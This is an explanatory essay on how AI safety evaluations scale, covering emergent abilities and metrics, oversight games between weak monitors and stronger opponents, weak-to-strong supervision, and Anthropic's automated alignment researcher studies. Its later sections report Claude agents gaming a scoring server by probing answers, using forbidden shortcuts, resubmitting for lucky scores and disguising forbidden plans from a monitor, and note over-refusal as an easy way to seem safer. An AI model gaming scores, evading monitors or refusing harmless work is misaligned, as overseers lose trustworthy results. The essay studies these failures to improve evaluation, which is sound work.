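Some jumps in performance appear because of how researchers score the tests. The debate about this, which concerns language models' skills, began when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which models performed at chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. The paper compared this to a phase transition and said nobody could have predicted it from smaller models.

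Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number, and each digit is independently correct with probability *p*. If the test gives credit only when the whole number is right, the score is *p* to the tenth power:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole number is right |
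|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The ability in the left column improves steadily, while the score in the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises gently with the logarithm of a model's size. If a test reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size.

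The argument does not explain away every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large exams at successive points in training, using the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and found the same tipping point as with accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objected to the statistical test for a jump. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four successively larger models would not count as a jump, though most people would call them one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same moment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

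The metric explanation is weak for Pan's motorway, because commute time is a continuous measure and the change was in whether a car joined the traffic or stood still. The explanation matters more for tests such as the rule about asking before an irreversible step. A researcher who records only whether the agent asked may see a perfect record at one level and a poor one at the next. Recording how close the agent came to acting without asking, for example by the probability it gave to each action, might reveal a gradual decline.

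But sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If a database migration has ten steps and any mistake destroys the data, the right-hand column of the table shows the results that matter to the customer. Finer measurement makes the jump predictable, but the jump can still cause harm.

### A supervisor less able than the system

As AI systems become more capable, people expect to rely on weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a contest between an overseer, which tries to prevent misconduct, and an opponent told to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

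$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here *E_G* is the overseer's rating and *E_H* is the opponent's. At equal ratings each wins half the time. A player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Each model receives a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues asked how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. They proposed a curve with three parts:

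$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{1} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{1} + \alpha (g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{2} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

*E_d* is the model's rating in the game, *g* is its general ability, and α is the number of rating points gained per point of general ability. Below *g₁* a model can't play at all, so a slight increase in ability doesn't change its rating. Between *g₁* and *g₂* its rating rises linearly with *g*. Above *g₂* it plays perfectly, so its rating can't rise further.

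A counting game was used to test the prediction that ratings stay flat, then rise, then flatten again as models become more intelligent. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings followed the predicted pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models. The weaker programs had no useful strategy, and once a model had found the winning rule, extra intelligence did not improve its rating.

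The curve is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly, which can mislead testers. If all the models available for testing lie on the lower flat stretch, an opponent's skill looks constant until the next generation of models reaches the rising part.

The main experiments used four games and fitted straight lines to the ratings. The last column gives the chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 points ahead in *general* ability:

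| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden sixth by discussion and voting | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector decides whether a program contains hidden functions | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
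| Wargames | A monitor contains an AI in a narrated simulation | Monitors improve, opponents stay roughly level | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues computed these rates from the fitted lines rather than by counting wins, assuming that neither side reaches a plateau and that oversight uses the best possible number of stages. Debate looks far safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random is right half the time, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. At this gap, the computed judge does barely better than chance. The judges' rating still rises with ability, which is more encouraging than the computed rate itself.

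The rate therefore depends on the game as well as on the gap, and a slope can have an unexpected cause. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often because more of their programs worked at all. Among programs that worked, those by stronger models were no harder to detect. A tester who used the win rate to judge whether concealment improves with capability would have reached the wrong conclusion.

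#### Splitting the gap into stages

Oversight can also proceed in small steps, much as tests can get gradually harder. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, as it is across the levels of a test scale.

Suppose the target is 800 Elo points ahead of the overseer in general ability, that ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability, and that the game favours overseers by 400 points when both sides are equally able. In a single stage the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two stages each contest is even, and the chance of success is 50% × 50%, or 25%. Four stages give the best result, about 33%. With eight, each stage is more likely to succeed, but all eight must succeed, and the overall chance falls to about 27%. If the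 game favours neither side, a single stage is best and succeeds only 1% of the time. So adding stages helps only when the game favours the overseer, and only up to a point.

Engels and colleagues list serious limits. They assumed that the stages are independent, but an error in one could carry into the next. The opponents were told to misbehave but not trained to. Ratings based on public votes also reflect what people like, as well as ability. Related work on weak-to-strong supervision studies the same gap by training strong models on weaker models' answers.

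### Longer and harder tasks

The fourth quantity changes the kind of failure as well as its rate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper with several authors from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different every time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and *variance* measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

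$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The sums run over all tasks *i*. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are entirely random.

Two models can both succeed 50% of the time but differ in error-incoherence. Suppose each model attempts ten coding tasks, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first always solves five of the tasks and always fails the other five, while the second solves each task in half of its attempts, so trying again would help only the second. The first model's variance is zero on every task, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's squared bias and variance are both 0.25 on every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

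Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, real programming tasks and questions about safety. Wherever they could measure it, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could also explain the rise. To separate the two, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

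In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned to move towards the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

From this, Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced systems will fail on complex tasks more like an industrial accident than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for tasks with a clear right answer. They note that a badly specified goal adds its own bias, which might dominate as the other errors shrink. Pan's motorway agent is an example, because it systematically parked the car when doing so earned reward. The measure is a proportion, so it can rise while total error falls, and it doesn't reflect how much harm each failure does.

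As tasks get harder, changes in the kind of failure matter as much as changes in the failure rate. On short tasks, a few runs may be enough to show whether an agent follows a rule, because it does much the same thing each time. On long tasks, the same agent may follow the rule in one run and break it in the next, so a single run without violations is weak evidence. Averaging several answers can reduce the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

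### Why long test tasks are scarce

Good long tasks for testing AI agents are hard to make. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, gives guidance on designing them in its *Desiderata*. A task should take a human professional at least six hours, and in some cases more than 20. Solutions must not be available online, because the agent may remember them. The task should behave the same way on every run, which rules out most live websites. A program should be able to score it, ideally with partial credit. Much of the difficulty should come from ordinary problems such as messy data and a broken software setup, rather than from one clever puzzle.

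The obvious shortcut for making a long task is to join short ones together. METR accepts this but warns that the links can be "horribly contrived", as when one task yields a password that unlocks the instructions for the next. Such a chain may also add little information, because if the short tasks are independent, a researcher can calculate an agent's chance of completing the chain from its success rates on the parts. Long tasks are worth building because their parts can affect each other. An early decision may cause trouble hours later, or the agent may lose an instruction along the way, as happened in Summer Yue's inbox.

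METR also asks for an even spread of difficulty and for tasks that are hard for different reasons. If every task in a collection requires the agent to log in to a website, a small improvement at logging in makes the total score jump. The researchers' choice of tasks can therefore cause a jump, as can a real change in behaviour or an all-or-nothing metric.

METR uses its collection to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The estimate requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger collection, but it still contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In a progress report covering February, METR (2026) described the collection as "nearly saturated".

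The estimates were therefore very uncertain at the lengths that matter most. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The collection had few tasks of 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above that length as unreliable. When a test has too few hard tasks, scores flatten near the top because of a limit in the test rather than in the models.

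These are tests of ability and not of safety, but a safety test for a two-day task needs a two-day task too.

### Why the quantities can't be tested one at a time

A smooth curve is evidence of how results change with one quantity while the others stay fixed, and results may not change smoothly with those others. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score changed smoothly with optimisation pressure and reward model size, but not with the amount of training data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance whatever their size, and above that they improved. Aouad and colleagues, using newer models, fitted one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold may be specific to the 2022 setup.

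Gao and colleagues also tried a language model five times larger. It started from better answers and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that a more capable model is no more prone to overoptimisation, whereas Pan's results with agents suggest that it is. The two experiments differ in many ways, and Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, but a researcher who had only one of the papers could reach either conclusion, depending on which paper it was.

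Even a scale that measures a single quantity may not work across methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one does not carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Hägele and colleagues varied both model size and question difficulty, and found that the effect of size depended on difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Someone who had tested only easy questions would have expected larger models to solve the problem.

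Moving from a test to real use usually raises all four quantities together. A newer model has had more optimisation, is more capable, is further ahead of its supervisor and receives longer jobs. With five settings for each quantity, testing every combination takes 625 experiments, compared with 17 for changing one quantity at a time from a common starting point. At 30 runs per experiment, that is 18,750 runs against 510. Even testing every combination could miss failures that are too rare to turn up in 30 runs.

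A plan that takes less work is to test a few combinations near the intended use and write down beforehand what the separate curves predict for them. Gao and colleagues made this kind of advance prediction for one quantity when they fixed their formula before collecting data at higher pressure. If a prediction fails at a combination that is still harmless, researchers learn about an interaction between two of the quantities before anything important depends on it.

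## Carrying a supervision method from small models to production models

Developers train today's models largely on people's judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could read all of it well enough to judge whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. For the same reason, nobody could check whether a method for supervising such a model had worked.

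Researchers therefore set up smaller experiments in which the supervisor knows less than the model but somebody else knows the right answer. One is *sandwiching*, which Burns and colleagues credit to Ajeya Cotra (2021) and Samuel Bowman (2022). Suppose a model answers medical questions better than most people but worse than doctors. People without medical training supervise it using the method under test, and doctors then mark its answers. If the answers come close to the doctors' standard, the method has drawn out knowledge that the supervisors lacked. Sandwiching tests real human supervision, but every trial needs two groups of people, and it works only in subjects where experts still do better than the model.

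*Weak-to-strong supervision* replaces the human supervisor with a small model, the system that knows more with a larger model, and the experts with a dataset of known answers. Researchers can run the experiment quickly with any pair of models. It tests whether the strong model learns the right task from a teacher that makes mistakes. The strong model isn't given a hostile aim, unlike in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, where the stronger model was told to get past the weaker one.

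### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps. Researchers train the small model on right answers and measure its accuracy, which they call the weak performance. The small model then labels new examples, mistakes included, and the large model trains on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the large model on right answers, to find the best it can do. This is the strong ceiling. *Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the weak performance and the ceiling that the method covers. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), it is

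$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when it trains on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% when it trains on the small model's labels, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. If it only copies the small model, it gets 60% and PGR is 0. If it gets 54%, it does worse than the small model and PGR is −0.2.

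PGR is a share of the performance gap, so it is less reliable when the gap is small. A one-point fluctuation in accuracy changes PGR by 0.03 when the gap is 30 points and by 0.5 when the gap is two points. Computing PGR also means measuring the ceiling, which requires correct answers. Nobody has these for the real task, so researchers can compute PGR only on the lower levels of a test scale.

A large student model can outperform its teacher because it has usually learned much of the task already from the text in its first training. The teacher's labels mainly indicate which of its abilities the researchers want. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that scores 60% alone and 75% after training on labels from a teacher that scores 70%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models get different questions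 right.

### What worked in 2023

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR when the student simply trained on the teacher's labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-way questions about language, ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A bonus for confidence |
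| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person prefers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

Plain training rewards the student for copying its teacher's mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence bonus, a term that strengthens the student's own confident predictions even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the bonus raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse when the student was only a little larger than its teacher.

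With intermediate models, the small model trains a slightly larger one, which trains a still larger one, and so on. On chess, PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened, so several small steps worked better than one large step. Smaller steps helped only a little on the language questions, where a wider gap did no harm, and not at all on preferences. Engels and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their games, where extra stages of oversight helped only if the game favoured the overseer.

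No method worked well on all three kinds of task, and results were worst on preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Someone who had tested only the language questions would have been far too optimistic.

The researchers conceded that their experiments differed from the real problem in two ways. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, because so much of its training text was written by people. It could easily learn to imitate its human supervisors, errors included, whereas a large model in 2023 may not have been able to imitate a small one as easily. Their results also showed that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which may not hold when the teachers are human. Second, the training text contained many examples of people doing the tested tasks well. This may have made the large model's knowledge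 artificially easy to draw out, compared with knowledge that no person has written down.

Burns and colleagues also disclosed that they had checked their methods against the right answers many times while improving them. To limit this problem, they did not use GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets until the end. The problem became much larger when AI agents did the research.

### Nine agents and a chat dataset

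In April 2026 Anthropic reported on an attempt to have its model Claude do research on weak-to-strong supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the teacher still did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

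The experiments used three datasets. The student had to pick the better of two chat replies in one, judge whether a solution to a math problem was right in another, and judge whether a program was correct in the third. Each dataset had an ordinary test and a second test from a different source or with harder problems. For programs, the student trained on easy and medium problems and was then tested on harder ones.

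Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat dataset and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each starting from a different vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. The agents wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a common forum. They never received the right answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, their best PGR was 0.97.

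The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, had far more working hours and could ask for as many scores as they liked, while the people tuned existing methods. Anthropic's news post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. The result is good evidence that a large, cheap search can find high scores on a clearly scored problem.

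Wen and colleagues next tested two of the agents' ideas on the other datasets, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice what people had achieved. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues traced this to its reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics. A method can therefore transfer to one new task and fail on another, depending on how well the strong model does each task before training.

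### Fitting a method to its test set

A test score becomes less trustworthy each time researchers use it to choose between methods. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each would be right 75% of the time in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If these chance errors are independent across methods, the best of the 150 will typically score about 78.6%. If the weak supervisor scores 65% and the ceiling is 85%, that method's true performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5, but its reported PGR is 0.68. In practice, methods tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which makes the effect smaller. Researchers can avoid this bias by scoring the chosen method on a second test that played no part in the choice.

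The April experiment had no such test on the chat dataset. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose among models. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the copy that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

Besides benefiting from luck, some agents used the PGR to find right answers. They identified the five questions they were least sure about, changed their prediction on one question at a time, and checked whether the PGR rose. Limiting the number of submissions did not help much, because the agents budgeted them more carefully and continued. The tricks disappeared only at limits as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

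Other shortcuts avoided the supervision problem altogether. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and used each group's success rate. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and whenever they fixed the setup, the agents found new ones. This is also why the main search used the chat dataset, which was harder to exploit.

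Because of these shortcuts, scores can keep improving after a test has stopped being a meaningful problem. A student that picks the most common answer can earn a high PGR without learning anything from its teacher, and the method would be useless where no such pattern exists. Wen and colleagues found that the harder second tests did not reveal this. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also scored well on them, presumably because the researchers had built the first and second tests in much the same way. Wen and colleagues recommend searching for methods on several datasets at once and then testing them on new ones.

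Reading the agents' records is an imperfect safeguard. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three such projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that a run produces a couple of hundred jargon-filled code submissions and that researchers who look through them often form wrong impressions. The models sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would.

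### Half a point on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model, using the company's own training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best configuration raised the score on the held-out test by half a point, which was within the noise.

The published accounts differ on which idea was tested in production. According to Anthropic's news post, the company tried the agents' most effective method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this and said that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. But the technical post describes an idea with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat dataset, below both the 0.97 record and another of the post's examples, at 0.93. The technical account is more likely to be right, because it names the method and its explanation of the failure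 depends on how that method works. If so, the near-perfect laboratory results and the lack of effect in production come from different methods, and Anthropic has published no production test of the idea that did best on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues' method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is right on each kind of question, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's answers with the teacher's labels. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses the student's predictions to correct them again.

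For example, suppose the teacher prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on questions like this one. If the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation yields 42%, and the teacher's label stands. A strong model with faint opinions therefore corrects very little.

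Wen and colleagues think the base model's preferences between replies were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it to choose a single letter, A or B. They did not let it reason before answering, or compare the probabilities it gave to whole replies. This explanation fits the method, but it remains a guess until someone tries those alternatives. The weakness resembles that of the second idea, which failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses.

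Noise makes the half-point improvement doubtful, and its size is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues did not give a weak performance or a ceiling for the production test, so readers cannot convert the improvement into a PGR. It would be 0.5 if the gap between them was one point, but 0.025 if the gap was 20 points.

### Ten known failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), followed some of the April recommendations. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to stop misbehaving in ten ways that researchers already knew how to measure. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that get past a model's refusals), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data being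 processed), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Its score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. This resembles PGR, but the top of the scale is a perfect score, not the best the model can do, so the two numbers are not comparable.

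The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a poor result on one benchmark lowers it sharply. A method that closes 90% of two gaps and 10% of a third scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that makes no progress on one gap scores zero.

Several rules were meant to prevent the April tricks. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not send in answers one at a time. They could not see any benchmark questions, copy a stronger model's behaviour or use a larger model to write training data. Before each run, a second Claude model checked the code against these rules. Each agent also had to write a description of its method in advance, and nobody could change that description once results came in.

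#### Results on tests the agents had not seen

For each failure, the evaluator kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model. The same training methods also worked when the researchers applied them afresh to each of several models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Another test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the failure in a conversation of several turns with the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, at both model sizes.

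Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the larger-model and Petri tests, so the Petri results are stronger evidence than the hidden-benchmark results. By design, the hidden benchmarks also tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, and a model that has stopped doing that might still lie when instructed to. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from the same collection as the visible one.

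An additional experiment measured what combining benchmarks contributed. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two benchmarks not used in the optimisation, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and made the model 11.9% worse on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but the average change on benchmarks the team had not seen was close to zero. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests, and these methods had often scored best. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%, because a model that refuses nearly everything rarely assists with anything harmful.

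Optimising several benchmarks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On deception, the Petri score was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method halfway up the leaderboard and 5.7 for the winner, where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues offer three possible reasons: further optimisation on these benchmarks may bring no more safety gains, the small models may be near their limit, or steady gains may look flat in so small a sample. They did not test which is correct.

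The checks on general ability were also loose, since a method passed unless its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. General knowledge held up in eight of the ten reported methods and school mathematics in seven, but the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each of these drops was within the statistical uncertainty, but their consistency suggests a real decline.

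#### People and cheating

As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Averages can also exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reported in its summary that the average human proposal closed 20% of the gap and Claude's methods closed 85%, but that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

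A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. The 2.4% is a minimum because the monitor may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

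### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The test closest to production used a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. It had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher. It is slightly less capable, scoring 156 on a general index of ability against 158 for Opus 4.8. The setup was meant to imitate a future in which a current model helps make its stronger successor safe.

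The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried to improve the model's score on a Petri audit covering ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of these significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it show more signs of recognising the test. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closes 72%.

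This is an impressive result for so little data, but there are reasons to discount the comparison. The 65% comes from the audit whose score the agent was trying to improve, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this run. It is also the best result from more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's full training presumably had many aims besides these ten, so the released model was not trained specifically for this score. The difference might be larger than seven points on a fresh audit.

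Trials of the same approach on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, suggest what limits it. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a combined measure of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Another scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal accounted for most of the rejections on both models. The researchers had set a limit on such refusals in advance because refusing more is the easiest way to appear safer.

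Chen and colleagues list further limits. Their methods apply only to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and these are imperfect proxies for misbehaviour in real use. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that production models go through, and their capability tests covered only general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The paper's final title reflects part of this caution by limiting the claim to well-characterized failures, while the blog version is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

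In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that beyond that limit, research can look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so developers train the next model with false confidence. They set aside deliberate sabotage by an AI researcher and cases where everybody knows that no solution has been found. Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate, because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to decide whether a fix works. This reduces reliance on human judgement about each method, but developers still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

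### What differed between the two studies

The April method did almost nothing on a production model, while the August agent got close to a released model's score. It is tempting to conclude that the problem of transfer had been solved in four months. But the two production tests measured different things, and the August study tested transfer to larger models only on open ones:

| | April, Claude Sonnet 4 | August, larger open models | August, early Claude Opus 4.8 |
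|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agents searched | A 4-billion-parameter student | Models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | The checkpoint itself |
| Where the researchers measured the result | Sonnet 4 | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The same checkpoint |
| Ideas tried on the final model | One | One per failure | More than 50 |
| Test | Withheld | Hidden benchmark and Petri audit | The audit that the agent was optimising |
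| Result | Half a point, within noise | Improvement on almost every comparison | 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released model |

On Opus 4.8, the agent searched directly on the large model, so nothing was transferred from a small one. The result supports skipping the lower levels of the test scale and looking for methods on the model they are meant for. That is possible only while trial and error on that model is harmless and fast. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure that appears only after days of work would allow far fewer than 50 attempts.

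The size of the step up between models may explain the difference between the April result and the results on larger open models. A factor of 4.7 from a 7-billion-parameter model gives at most about 33 billion parameters. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, but the step up to it from a 4-billion-parameter student was probably much bigger. Nobody has applied the August recipes from the small models to the Opus checkpoint without further searching, so we don't know whether they would still work after a step of that size.

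Searching on several benchmarks has the best direct support, because the August experiments with a single benchmark produced methods that did not carry over to other benchmarks. The April agents also searched on one dataset. But the August experiments measured transfer between benchmarks for models of the same size, and the best April idea did transfer to mathematics and code. Nobody has repeated the April search on several datasets and then tried the result on Sonnet 4.

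The tasks also differed. In April the strong model had to learn from a teacher that was often wrong, and the method depended on the strong model having clear opinions of its own. In August there was no such teacher. The agents built training examples from templates, public data and the model's own answers, often using simple rules to decide which answers were right, and benchmarks measured the outcome. The August study is therefore evidence about removing known faults, and it adds little to what is known about supervisors who cannot recognise a right answer. Sonnet 5 was only two points weaker than Opus 4.8 on the index, and it did not have to judge Opus's answers to questions beyond its own knowledge.

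The August models may also have had more room for improvement. Chen and colleagues picked small models that did badly on each failure, and the Opus checkpoint had missed most of its safety training. Without a ceiling for the April test, we can't tell how much Sonnet 4 could have improved. The agents were also newer in August, which might matter, although the methods in both studies mostly combined known techniques.

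Some of these explanations would take little work to check. Anthropic could try April's best idea on Sonnet 4, if it has not already, report the weak performance and the ceiling, and ask the model for its preferences in the richer ways that Wen and colleagues suggested. It could also apply the small-model recipes from August to the Opus checkpoint unchanged. A fresh audit of the checkpoint that reached 65%, with scenarios not used in the search, would take the least work because the 2,400 training examples already exist.

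## Failures planted on purpose as test problems

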